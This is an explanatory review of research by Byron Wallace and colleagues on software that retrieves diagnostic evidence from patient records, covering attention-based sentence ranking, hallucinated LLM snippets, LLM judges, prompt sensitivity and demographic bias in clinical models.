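# Byron Wallace and colleagues on finding evidence in patient records and interpretable diagnostic risk prediction

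## The problem of finding evidence in patient records

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's notes, reports, test results and codes. Byron Wallace, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, has worked with colleagues there and with clinicians at the city's Brigham and Women's Hospital on software that searches this file for passages relevant to a possible diagnosis. A radiologist who suspects a brain tumour, for example, would enter that diagnosis as a query and receive a few evidence snippets, which are short passages from the patient's earlier notes. Hospitals usually hold this information already, but clinicians don't have time to read it.

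### Why the record goes unread

One line in an old note can change how a doctor reads a scan. In *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (large language models), Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023) give the example of a patient who takes anticoagulants after recent surgery at the back of the skull. This patient is at risk of bleeding inside the head, but a scan doesn't show that the patient was prescribed anticoagulants.

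McInerney, Dabiri and colleagues (2020) say in *Query-Focused EHR Summarization to Aid Imaging Diagnosis* that a radiologist typically has under ten minutes to interpret a case, write the report and pass on the findings. Most of that time goes to the thousands of images in an MRI or CT scan. The patient's record may hold hundreds of notes, so the radiologist usually works from the few lines that the ordering physician wrote on the request. The paper gives no citation for the ten-minute figure, which presumably comes from the radiologists on the team.

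Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes on file at each of 730,968 emergency department visits in a Wisconsin health system. The median rose from 5 notes in 2006 to 359 notes (about 58,700 words) in 2022, when nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. Some of that growth is an artefact, because the record system only went live in 2006 and most patients started with an almost empty file. But the median still doubled between 2014, when it was 176, and 2022. An emergency physician who sees three new patients an hour has 20 minutes for each, including the examination and paperwork.

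A lot of this text is repetition, a problem clinicians call "note bloat". Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system and marked every run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. They found that 50.1% of the text was duplicate. The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020, though the collection starts in 2015, so the earliest notes may have had less to match against. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found the same trend at another academic medical centre, where outpatient notes grew 60% longer between 2009 and 2018 and their redundancy rose by 11 percentage points.

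Steinkamp and colleagues attribute this to the design of record software rather than to careless doctors. The software generally requires a new document for each encounter and each author, so a fact that still matters becomes hard to find unless someone copies it forward. Copying keeps the fact visible but makes the next note longer. It also spreads mistakes, until there are too many copies to correct. A search tool can therefore find the same sentence many times, including in notes written long after it stopped being true.

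### What missed diagnoses cost

*Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (McInerney, Flynn and colleagues, 2024) cites as motivation an estimate that diagnostic errors cause around 795,000 serious harms a year in the United States. The estimate comes from *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023), which defines serious harm as death or permanent disability.

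Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated the number of these patients. For each of fifteen dangerous diseases, they multiplied the number of new cases a year by the share of patients who suffer serious harm after a missed or delayed diagnosis. For stroke, 952,000 cases and an error rate of 17.5% give about 166,000 missed strokes, and a serious-harm rate of 9.8% of all cases gives about 94,000 people dead or disabled. The team then applied average rates to all other vascular events, infections and cancers, which brought the total to 603,000. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of serious harms to those three categories, so the team divided by 0.758 to cover every other disease. The result is 795,000 patients (371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities), with a plausible range from 598,000 to 1,023,000.

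In an editorial in the same journal, *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) accept that the problem is large but doubt the size of the estimate. They point out that every harm rate in the calculation depends on one average, taken from five studies in which 374 of 1,216 diagnostic errors (30.8%) led to death or permanent disability. Two of the five asked physicians to recall an error, and physicians probably recall the serious ones. Two more selected records that already showed warning signs of harm. The fifth used voluntary incident reports and probably underestimated the harm rate. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also object to treating a missed secondary diagnosis as if it were as harmful as a missed principal one. When Newman-Toker's team counted only principal diagnoses, they got 549,000, which Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues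 think is closer to the truth.

A 2022 review of emergency departments, also led by Newman-Toker, supplied the error rates for five of the fifteen diseases and is also disputed. Emergency medicine organisations called its conclusions misleading and incomplete in their *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022). ACEP Now's *an incorrect report on emergency department diagnostic errors* (2023) objected that the review had estimated how often errors happen from three small studies with a total of 1,758 patients. That objection concerns the review's overall error rate, which was not used to calculate the 795,000 figure.

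We can't tell from the total, whether it is half a million or 800,000, how many of these harms a better search of the record would prevent. Some diagnoses fail because nobody ordered the right test, and no old note would have helped. The estimate also leaves out false alarms. Newman-Toker and colleagues warn that catching more disease should not count as improving diagnosis if it also produces more false positives, and a tool that shows doctors reasons for suspicion could easily do both.

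### The group and its three systems

Denis Jered McInerney, the first author of the 2020 and 2024 papers, was a doctoral student at Northeastern under Wallace and Jan-Willem van de Meent, who had moved to the University of Amsterdam by the time of the later paper. Hiba Ahsan, also at Northeastern, led the 2023 paper. Geoffrey Young of Brigham and Women's is a co-author of all three. A radiologist drew up the hierarchy of diagnoses for the first system, and a clinician wrote the list of risk factors for the last. Clinicians on the team also rated what each system produced. Because they were colleagues of the people who built the systems, every rating calls for some caution. The papers are joint work and don't separate Wallace's opinions from those of his co-authors.

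All three systems start from a query, which is the diagnosis or risk factor a clinician wants evidence for. The 2020 system ranks the sentences in a patient's past notes. It was trained on diagnosis codes that appeared later in patients' records to learn which sentences tend to precede which diagnoses. Ahsan's system skips this training and instead prompts a general language model to determine from each note whether the patient has the condition or is at risk of it and, if so, to give the evidence. The 2024 system collects evidence similarly and passes it to a second model, which estimates the patient's risk and shows how much each snippet raised or lowered the estimate.

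These systems are meant to help clinicians find evidence, although two of them learn by predicting diagnoses. In his undated *Research Statement*, McInerney recalls that the clinicians he worked with found a summary of the information relevant to a prediction more helpful than an accurate prediction. He gives no numbers and is reporting conversations rather than a study. Still, the clinicians' preference explains why the group used so much scarce clinician time to rate snippets, when accuracy scores would have been far easier to compute.

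### Terms and measures

Hospitals assign ICD (International Classification of Diseases) codes to patient visits mainly for billing and statistics, so the codes already exist in bulk, whereas having doctors mark every relevant sentence in a set of records would be very expensive. Training a model on labels that were made for another purpose and only roughly indicate the wanted answer is called distant supervision, and the 2020 system depends on it. By 2024, McInerney and colleagues had abandoned the codes as too noisy and too coarse in time, since they arrive only at the end of a hospital stay.

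Evidence is extractive if the system copies it word for word from the record, and abstractive if a model writes new text based on the record. A copied sentence may be irrelevant or out of date, but it is in the record. An abstractive model can combine facts from different parts of a long note, but it can also hallucinate, producing evidence that the note does not support.

All three papers use a model called ClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on clinical notes that turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that software can compare. Two research teams released different models under that name in 2019. The 2020 paper uses one, and the later papers use the other.

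Precision is the share of the retrieved items that are right, and recall is the share of the right items that the system retrieved. If a record holds ten useful sentences and a system shows eight, six of them useful, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Low precision wastes the clinician's time, and low recall makes the clinician miss useful facts. Recall is much harder to measure, because someone has to read the whole record to find what the system missed.

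AUROC applies to systems that give every item a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC can make a search tool look better than it is. Suppose a record has 1,000 sentences, 10 of them useful, and the AUROC is 0.9. On average, a useful sentence then outranks 90% of the 990 useless ones, which leaves about 99 above it, more than a radiologist with ten minutes will scroll through.

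### Where the records came from

One of the group's two sources was MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, covering 2001 to 2012. Other researchers can obtain it and repeat the experiments. McInerney and colleagues admitted in 2020 that it suits the purpose imperfectly, because intensive-care patients are not the patients whose scans a radiologist ordinarily reads.

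The other source is private records from Brigham and Women's Hospital. For the 2020 paper, the team collected the records of every patient from 2004 to 2019 who had had a brain MRI and at least one emergency visit. Of these 22,191 patients, 19,841 had the kinds of notes the model uses. The team required an emergency visit to favour patients who had no settled diagnosis when they were scanned. Ahsan and colleagues used the records of Brigham emergency patients from 2010 to 2015 who had brain imaging within 48 hours of arrival and more than ten notes. The 2024 risk model used only MIMIC-III.

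Ahsan and colleagues explain that HIPAA, the US law that protects patients' health information, and their institution's policy also restricted them to models they could run in-house, which ruled out hosted services such as OpenAI's. They wanted openly available models anyway, so that others could reproduce the results, and chose Flan-T5 XXL (11.3 billion parameters) and Mistral-Instruct (7 billion). They conceded that larger proprietary models might do better. The two they chose are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the scores in these papers show how such models performed in 2023 and 2024.

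### What "interpretable" can mean

People use the word "interpretable" for at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

If a snippet of evidence comes with the note it is based on, a doctor can read the note to check whether the snippet is true. The doctor can do this even if nobody understands how the model works internally.

An explanation can also be judged by whether it looks sensible to an expert. Researchers can test this by asking clinicians, but a clinician's approval is weaker evidence than it seems. McInerney describes a separate project on models that match text to regions of a medical image. The models produced heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the regions with the most weight, and at first glance these looked reasonable. When the researchers changed the text, the heatmaps did not change as expected, which a doctor who saw only one heatmap could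 not have noticed.

A faithful explanation shows what actually determined the model's output, whether or not the explanation looks plausible. If a model relies on something silly, a faithful explanation will look silly too, which gives a doctor good reason to distrust the prediction.

The 2024 paper has "interpretable" in its title and defines the term narrowly. McInerney and colleagues call interpretability "a famously ambiguous term" and say in a footnote that they mean an explicit measure of what each piece of evidence contributes to an output. This is a kind of faithfulness, but it covers only the step from the snippets to the predicted risk, not the earlier step in which a language model writes the snippets from a note. If the model makes up a snippet, the system can still correctly report how much that snippet raised the predicted risk, and the doctor will find out it was made up only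 by opening the note.

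## Ranking sentences by attention, trained on later diagnosis codes

McInerney and colleagues lacked labelled sentences, so they trained their 2020 model to predict later ICD codes from earlier notes. McInerney's intuition, described in his research statement, is that a sentence that helps predict a diagnosis is probably relevant to it. The model gives each sentence a weight when it makes a prediction, and the team wanted those weights because they can be used to rank the sentences for a radiologist.

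### Building a training example

Each example splits a patient's record into past and future at a time t. To set t, the team looked for persistent codes, meaning codes that appear at least twice in a record, and then used a relevant radiology report from the year before the code first appeared. The input is the notes from before t, split into sentences. A diagnosis is positive if its persistent code appears after t, and negative if its code never appears in the record.

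The diagnoses come from the radiologist's hierarchy, which has 3,310 entries on up to six levels, from broad headings such as "Neoplasm" down to single ICD codes. A broad heading counts as positive if any diagnosis beneath it is positive. The Brigham records yielded 88,856 training examples, but the team used only 10,000 because it ran short of memory.

Most patients never get most diagnoses, so a model could do well by always answering no. McInerney and colleagues reweighted the training examples to prevent this. The model could still ignore the notes and learn only which diagnoses are common, so they also sampled negative diagnoses in the same proportions as positive ones. This way, the name of a diagnosis alone didn't help predict the answer.

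The labels remained rough. For the patients in the evaluations, radiologists read the later reports and listed the relevant diagnoses. Their lists included only 107 of the 338 diagnoses from the codes, plus 105 that the codes had missed. Some of this mismatch may not be error, since the radiologists read at most a year ahead and listed only what they thought clinically relevant. But the mismatch helps explain why the group's 2024 system takes its labels from later notes instead.

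### From attention weights to a ranked list

ClinicalBERT turns each sentence into a vector, which an extra layer shortens from 768 numbers to 64. Call the vector for sentence i $s_i$, and the vector for the query $e_q$. The model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results (the dot product), which gives a large number when they point the same way. It then converts these numbers into attention weights that sum to 1 across the whole record:

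$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i \cdot e_q)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j \cdot e_q)}$$

If a record had three sentences with dot products of 2, 0 and 0, their weights would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The model uses the weights to blend all the sentence vectors into one summary vector, and predicts the diagnosis from that summary and the query:

$$c_q = \sum_i a_i s_i, \qquad P(y=1 \mid x,q) = \sigma\big(U_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(U_1[c_q, e_q] + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

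Here x is the set of sentences and y is 1 if the patient later receives the diagnosis. The U's and b's are numbers that the model learns, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and σ converts the result to a probability.

The paper's example is a patient who has new headaches or blurry vision before time t and is diagnosed with a brain tumour afterwards. For the query "Malignant Neoplasm of the Brain", or any broader heading that includes it, the model should predict a probability close to 1. McInerney and colleagues write that it would "hopefully" put high weights on the sentences about headaches and vision. It may not, because training rewards correct predictions regardless of which sentences get the weight.

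They tried three ways of turning a query into $e_q$. The indicator version learns a separate vector for each diagnosis, so it can't use the meaning of the name or accept a query that isn't on the list. The description version runs the diagnosis's written description through ClinicalBERT. The hierarchy version does the same with all the descriptions on the path from the top heading down to the diagnosis, which gives the model information about the kind of disease.

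### What the radiologists found

For the first evaluation, two radiologists tagged the sentences they considered relevant in the records of 35 patients, 1,840 sentences in all, under 162 queries. These tags served as reference summaries. The main comparison method was TF-IDF, which scores a sentence by the words it shares with the query's description and gives rare words more weight. For the second evaluation, which covered 23 queries for seven patients, radiologists judged the top 20 sentences from TF-IDF and from the hierarchy model without knowing which method had produced them.

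| Ranking method | AUROC | Precision in top 20 | Recall in top 20 | Precision, judged directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (TF-IDF) | 0.578 | 0.085 | 0.163 | 0.173 |
| Indicator | 0.531 | 0.074 | 0.126 | – |
| Description | 0.782 | 0.137 | 0.261 | – |
| Hierarchy | 0.842 | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.186 |
| Description, trained on MIMIC-III | 0.783 | 0.146 | 0.278 | – |
| Hierarchy, trained on MIMIC-III | 0.760 | 0.117 | 0.223 | – |

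The hierarchy model easily beats word matching on AUROC but barely beats it when radiologists judge the output. These results can both be true because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, and word matching can't rank most of the record. Word matching gave a score of zero to 1,479 of the 1,840 reference sentences because they shared no words with the query, so they tied with most of the irrelevant sentences. Even if the other 361 had outranked every irrelevant sentence, these ties would have limited the AUROC to about 0.60.

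A list of 20 needs only 20 good sentences, and word matching can often find some that name the diagnosis. The team noticed that in most of these matches, the patient already had the diagnosis or a doctor had listed it as a possibility. Such sentences are useful to a radiologist who doesn't know the history, but they are the easiest evidence to find. The trained models still did well on reference sentences that shared no words with the query.

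That doesn't explain everything, because the hierarchy model also had higher precision in its top 20 in the first evaluation (0.144 against 0.085). Word matching's precision then doubled when radiologists judged the output directly. McInerney and colleagues expected confirmation bias to raise scores in that setting, and a sentence that names the diagnosis is probably easy to accept when shown to a radiologist. The patients were also different, and the sample was small. If the 900 judged sentences were split evenly between the methods, the gap between 0.186 and 0.173 is about six sentences.

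Only about 2% of the sentences in these records were relevant, so 20 sentences picked at random would usually contain none. Of the 20 the hierarchy model selected, three or four were relevant. That is an improvement for someone who would otherwise read nothing, but the selection left out nearly three quarters of what the radiologists had tagged.

Disagreement between the radiologists limits how well any method could score on this test. Both annotated the same four cases, without guidelines on how much to mark. On the ten queries they had in common, they agreed on 40 sentences, but one marked 13 more and the other 110 more. The more generous radiologist would have a precision of 27% if scored against the stricter one. Some of the model's apparent mistakes are therefore sentences that a different radiologist would have accepted.

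The radiologists could also write their own queries, and for these, word matching had higher precision in the top 20 (0.110 against 0.069). The team suspects that the radiologists often wrote such a query with a particular sentence in mind and reused its words. A radiologist who had only a scan wouldn't have seen the sentence yet, so this result may overstate how well word matching would work in practice.

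Models trained on MIMIC-III's intensive-care patients transferred surprisingly well to the Brigham records. The description version did about as well as its Brigham-trained counterpart, with roughly half as many training examples. The hierarchy version did worse than the description version, although it had strictly more information, and the team couldn't say whether that was chance. This result makes the hierarchy version's lead among the Brigham-trained models look less secure.

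### Whether attention is a reliable guide

A model can predict codes without giving useful weights to sentences. Among the models trained on MIMIC-III, the indicator version was the best at predicting that dataset's codes, by a small margin (an AUROC of 0.698), but its ranking of sentences in the Brigham records was close to chance, at 0.540. So the intuition behind the system doesn't always hold, and whether it does seems to depend partly on how the query is worded.

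Wallace had good reason to expect trouble. A year earlier, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, had tested whether attention weights show which words are responsible for a model's output. In recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also move the attention in a film review from "waste" to "was", and the model would still classify the review as negative. One exception was the detection of diabetes codes in MIMIC-III, where moving the attention did change positive predictions, perhaps because a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They trained models to match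 the original predictions with different attention and succeeded, but the weights could not move as far as Jain and Wallace had moved them. The altered weights were also usually less useful to a simpler model. When that model detected diabetes, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.503 with the altered weights and 0.753 with the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the evidence of weak agreement and agreed that attention doesn't give the one true explanation of a prediction, but argued that it can still give a plausible one.

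The 2020 system can be useful whichever side of this dispute is right, because it shows the radiologist a ranked list of sentences but not the predicted code. She reads each sentence and decides whether it matters. A sentence about headaches can be relevant to her even if it didn't drive the prediction. Researchers can also check the ranking against radiologists' judgements, as this team did, without knowing how the model reached its prediction. If a hospital displayed the predicted probability and presented the top sentences as the reasons for it, Jain and Wallace's objection would apply in full.

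The design also avoids one likely source of the problem. In a recurrent network, the vector for each word includes information from its neighbours, so a high weight on "was" may reflect the words around it. Jain and Wallace found much closer agreement in models that didn't mix words this way. The 2020 system encodes each sentence separately, so a high weight on a sentence can't come from information mixed in from its neighbours.

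### The wrong lung

The group tried the same idea on images in the heatmap project mentioned earlier. If a model learns to match reports to X-rays, its attention might show where in the image each sentence applies. *That's the Wrong Lung!* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2022) tested this on GLoRIA, a model another team released in 2021. GLoRIA divides a chest X-ray into a grid and computes attention from each word to each region with nearly the same formula as above. Developers often present the resulting heatmaps as a sign that such a model has connected the text to the right part of the image.

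The team compared the heatmaps with boxes that mark the anatomy mentioned in each sentence. GLoRIA had an AUROC of 0.691 for distinguishing pixels inside the correct box from pixels outside it. But the score barely changed when the team swapped "left" and "right", even in sentences about only one lung, or when they substituted a sentence from another patient's report. It dropped only when they replaced the boxes with boxes from other images. The heatmaps evidently depended on the X-ray and hardly at all on the text. Lungs fill most of a chest X-ray, so a map that always highlights the lungs will often overlap with the correct box.

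One radiologist rated the heatmaps for 50 examples on a scale from 1 to 5. The heatmaps averaged 3.1 for how much of the relevant region they covered, 1.8 for how much of the highlighted area was relevant, and 1.7 for how intuitive they were.

GLoRIA had learned from a different collection of X-rays, so the team retrained it on the kind they were testing and tried several repairs.

| Version | AUROC |
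|---|---|
| Original GLoRIA | 0.691 |
| Retrained | 0.558 |
| Retrained, hiding random words | 0.614 |
| Retrained, hiding clinical terms | 0.547 |
| Retrained, with an option to attend to nothing | 0.570 |
| Retrained on abnormal findings only | 0.559 |
| Retrained, then tuned on 30 examples with boxes | 0.639 |

None of the modified models matched the original's AUROC, but the radiologist gave the highest marks for precision and intuitiveness to the version that could attend to no part of the image. Many sentences in a report don't refer to any particular place, and models without this option often highlighted the edges or corners of the image when they went wrong. AUROC and the radiologist's ratings disagree partly because of the boxes. A sentence about the bottom of a lung may come with a box around the whole lung, so a precise heatmap gets little credit. The version with the option and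 the one tuned on 30 examples also responded most to swapping left and right, though still less than they should have.

McInerney and colleagues also found that a model could match sentences to images well without producing sensible heatmaps, much as a model could predict codes well without ranking sentences well. The 2020 paper reports no equivalent of the left-right test, such as changing the query and measuring how much the ranking changes. This would be a simple way to check whether the model picks evidence for the queried diagnosis or just sentences that sound serious.

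### Newer image-text models

Attention maps did no better in 2026. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered small patches of chest X-rays one at a time and recorded how much each patch affected the model's answer. In three versions of the medical model MedGemma and in the general model Qwen3-VL, patches that received more attention affected the answer slightly less (correlations from −0.050 to −0.168). LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the image. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive (about 0.06). Attention therefore seems to have carried almost no information about which patches mattered, rather than reliably pointing to the wrong ones. Heatmaps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the study's localisation tests, so a good map can pass them.

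Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used image editing to erase a finding from an X-ray. They kept only the cases where this reversed the model's answer and editing the background did not, so they knew which region the answer depended on. They then measured how well boxes based on the model's attention overlapped with that region, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The overlap averaged 14%, or 25% after tuning. The team's own method, MedFocus, blanks out one anatomical region at a time and measures the change in the model's output. It reached 38%, though the team also designed the benchmark.

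Both studies used fairly small open models, because researchers need access to a model's internals to read its attention. With closed models, they can only ask where something is. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* by Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) put that question to GPT-5.5 and other models. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average overlap of 0.24, while a fixed box in the centre of every image scored 0.10. Some models confused left and right on chest X-rays. *Your other Left!* (2025) had already found that GPT-4o and three other models failed to judge relative positions in medical images, and seemed to rely more on general knowledge of anatomy than on the scan. As in 2022, examples with boxes helped. Chen and colleagues added some to the training of a small open model and raised its overlap from 0.11 to 0.36.

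## Asking a language model to find and summarise the evidence

By 2023, general language models could answer questions about a clinical note without being trained to. Ahsan and colleagues therefore dropped the diagnosis codes that the 2020 ranker had learned from and asked a model about each note.

### Two questions for each note

The system looks for two kinds of evidence. Risk factors make a condition more likely in future, as anticoagulants do for bleeding inside the head. Signs suggest that the patient has the condition now or has had it before. For each kind, the model first gets a yes-or-no question about whether the patient is at risk of the condition or has it. The model gets a second prompt only if it answers yes, and must then explain why the patient is at risk or list the signs in the note.

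The model reads each note separately, so it can't combine facts from different notes. If one note records the surgery and another the anticoagulant, no single prompt contains both.

The team tried asking for the answer and the reasons in a single prompt, using 40 random notes, each paired with a random ICD code that the patient did not have. Flan-T5 correctly answered no for 7.5% of the notes and Mistral for 27.9%. (The second figure can't be exact, since 11 of 40 is 27.5%.) With two separate prompts, both models answered no for all 40 notes.

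Some of the single-prompt answers are medically implausible. For diabetes insipidus, a disorder of the body's water balance, Flan-T5 generated an explanation that the patient's heart catheter measured blood flow to the brain and that higher flow raised the risk. Mistral's answer listed Tylenol, a cool bath and ice packs as evidence of a risk of pneumocephalus, which is air inside the skull. When the team added worked examples to the prompt, the model produced evidence for almost every condition that the patient didn't have. One answer described a feeding tube slipping out of the body and into the brain. Ahsan and colleagues suspect that such prompts bias the model towards producing reasons for the queried diagnosis.

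The 40-note test was easy because a random ICD code usually has little to do with the patient, whereas a radiologist asks about a diagnosis that the scan already suggests. The yes-or-no question also misses real evidence. In a separate check on 20 Brigham patients, radiologists marked 200 past notes that contained evidence for diagnoses found in later reports. Mistral recognised 58.2% of these notes and Flan-T5 recognised 70.0%.

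### What three radiologists thought of the snippets

For comparison, the team built a baseline that only retrieves sentences from the record. GPT-3.5 lists the risk factors for a diagnosis, ClinicalBERT turns the list into a vector, and the system returns the 20 sentences whose vectors are most similar to it. The team did not test its 2020 ranker, so we don't know whether prompting works better.

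Three neuroradiologists from Brigham and Women's, with 8, 15 and 25 years of experience, judged the results for 16 combinations of patient and diagnosis, eight from each hospital's records. To save the radiologists' time, the team had discarded diagnoses with more than 20 snippets, which may have removed some of the noisiest queries. The radiologists imagined they were reading an emergency patient's scan and suspected the diagnosis. They checked whether each snippet was in the note, then rated it as not useful, weakly correlated, partially useful, useful or very useful. "Recent fossa surgery and now on anticoagulants" was very useful for a suspected bleed. A motorcycle accident was only weakly correlated with pneumocephalus, because it makes pneumocephalus more likely indirectly, by making a head injury more likely.

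| Method | Useful, MIMIC-III | Useful, Brigham | Hallucinated (average) | Recall of notes with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 47.7% | 59.0% | 4.9% | 58.2% |
| Flan-T5 | 41.5% | 48.4% | 9.4% | 70.0% |
| ClinicalBERT baseline | 34.4% | 39.7% | – | 80.4% |

The three methods rank in opposite orders on usefulness and recall, so the one with the most useful output also missed the most notes. The baseline's lead in recall presumably comes partly from always returning 20 sentences, even when the record contains nothing relevant. A radiologist with only ten minutes may still prefer Mistral's shorter list, but an empty result does not show that the patient has no relevant history.

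The radiologists found the models' snippets more concise than the baseline's sentences, which often came with chunks of badly formatted text. The team tried to hide which method had produced which text, but the radiologists could probably tell from the difference in style.

Agreement between the three radiologists was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is respectable, but it is based on ten snippets about a single patient.

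### Invented evidence, and evidence against

One query concerned chemoradiation necrosis, the death of brain tissue after combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Mistral wrote that the patient had a history of it, but nothing in the record supported this. Such a history would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether an abnormality on a scan is necrosis. Mistral had already answered yes to the first prompt, and the second prompt was only a request for reasons. Rejecting this snippet takes a doctor more reading than confirming a true one, because she has to read the whole note instead of finding one supporting sentence.

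Other invented evidence was vaguer. According to one snippet, a patient was taking many medications that can cause small vessel disease, but a radiologist who went through the note found no such medications.

For a patient with suspected demyelination (loss of the insulation around nerve fibres), Flan-T5's output included damaged nerve fibres and numbness and tingling in the arms and legs, none of which were in the patient's record. These false findings are easy to believe because they are typical of the disease. Only one patient in the test set had this query, so this was apparently the same patient for whom a radiologist preferred the baseline. That patient had a glioma, a brain tumour that can look like demyelination on MRI. The baseline had returned passages from a pathology report, according to which demyelination was less likely and the findings best fitted a glioma.

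The prompts could hardly have produced evidence against a diagnosis, because the questions are about why the patient is at risk and what signs there are, and the model gets no further questions if it answers no. Similarity search returns sentences about a disease whether they support the diagnosis or count against it. For a radiologist choosing between two diagnoses, the sentence that rules one out may be the most valuable in the record. The paper doesn't test the obvious addition of asking the model for evidence against the diagnosis.

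### Two ways to catch inventions

Ahsan and colleagues' first remedy is to withhold snippets when the model's confidence is low, as measured by the probability it assigned to its own output. Genuine snippets usually scored higher than invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models. But the reported rates imply that the radiologists flagged at most about two dozen invented snippets, and the paper doesn't give a cut-off or the number of genuine snippets it would remove. In the group's next system, confidence and predicted risk are alternative ways to sort the evidence. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) tested 16 open models on a different task, answering medical questions, and found that their confidence was only weakly aligned with their accuracy.

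The second remedy uses a language model as a judge, in three steps. Suppose a snippet lists hypertension, gout and a low platelet count as reasons a patient is at risk of intracranial haemorrhage.

1. The judge extracts the three risk factors.
2. It reads the note and answers whether the patient has each one.
3. For each factor that is present, it answers whether this is a risk factor for intracranial haemorrhage.

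A false claim about platelets should fail at the second step, and a mention of gout should fail at the third. The team used Mistral as the judge, including for Mistral's own snippets.

The second step caught 14 of 18 invented items, but it also rejected 5% to 14% of the genuine ones, depending on the model and the data. Because inventions are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct catches. Among 1,000 snippets with 50 inventions, a judge this accurate would catch about 39 and wrongly reject between 47 and 132 genuine snippets. When the team applied the judge to 150 more combinations of patient and diagnosis, it gave Mistral a hallucination rate of 8% to 9%, compared with 4.9% from the radiologists. False alarms may explain the difference. The judge ranked the three methods in the same order as the radiologists did.

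Usefulness was harder to judge. For Mistral's snippets, the correlation between the judge's and the radiologists' average scores for each query was 0.92 on MIMIC-III but 0.34 on the Brigham records. One badly judged diagnosis caused much of that drop, because each source had only eight queries. Without it, the Brigham correlation rises to 0.51.

Weak correlations count as useful in these scores. When the team counted them as useless, agreement fell on every measure except the baseline's correlation on MIMIC-III, which rose. The third step tests whether something is a risk factor in general, and a motorcycle accident arguably is one. The judge is never asked whether it matters for this patient, which is what the radiologist wants to know.

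Newer LLM judges also fail to detect hallucinations reliably. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* compared six models, including Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, with radiologists who looked for hallucinations. Agreement scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. The models missed some hallucinations and reported some that were not there.

### How much the wording matters

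Ahsan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try many versions of their prompts. Several of them, including McInerney and Wallace, also worked on a study of how much a prompt's wording can matter, *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues, 2024). The team hired twenty medical professionals to write instructions for 16 tasks, such as deciding from a patient's notes whether the patient abuses alcohol. They kept the instructions of the twelve who finished every task and wrote usable prompts, and tested those instructions on seven open models.

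The gap between the best and worst prompt wording reached 0.6 AUROC on the yes-or-no tasks, enough to separate a good classifier from a useless one. Several of these tasks had only 86 test records, so chance probably widened the largest gaps. Models trained on clinical text mostly did worse than their general-purpose counterparts. Experience with language models didn't explain who wrote good prompts, since some novices consistently did better than experienced users.

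The wording of a prompt also affected how accurate the predictions were for different groups of patients. When the models predicted deaths in hospital, the gap in AUROC between white and non-white patients reached 0.35 under some prompts, and the gap between men and women reached 0.19. The sample had only 49 non-white patients, so these figures are rough too. But a doctor who rephrased a question could not notice such a change in accuracy.

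In Ahsan's system, the clinician supplies only the name of the diagnosis and the developers write the rest of the prompt. The results therefore depend on the developers' wording rather than the clinician's. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* found in 2026 that open models were still sensitive to rewording and that medical training did not reliably fix this.

### Race and gender behind the yes

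A snippet can be true and relevant without showing why the model answered yes. Two later studies from the group looked inside models for the influence of a patient's race and gender.

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied activation patching to the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct. They ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male", copied some of the numbers it computed internally, and inserted them into a run on a different text. Without patching, the model described a typical multiple sclerosis patient as female 94% of the time, although the true share is about 76%. Inserting a strengthened "male" pattern at a single layer made every patient male and changed little else in the descriptions. Race was spread over more of the network and was harder to change.

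They then reused the yes-or-no question from the evidence system. They removed references to gender from hospital summaries of 1,000 women with anxiety and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model's answer was yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the "female" pattern than with the "male" one. In the corresponding test for race, the gap between "Black" and "white" was 8.25 points. Both gaps are averages over four prompts and varied a lot between prompts (standard deviations of 2.2 and 5.8 points). A tool that looks for evidence in one patient's notes should not add evidence from population statistics, even though women do receive more diagnoses of depression. In one sample answer under the "Black" pattern, the only reasons a clinician would see for the yes were the patient's anxiety and her interest in alternative medicine.

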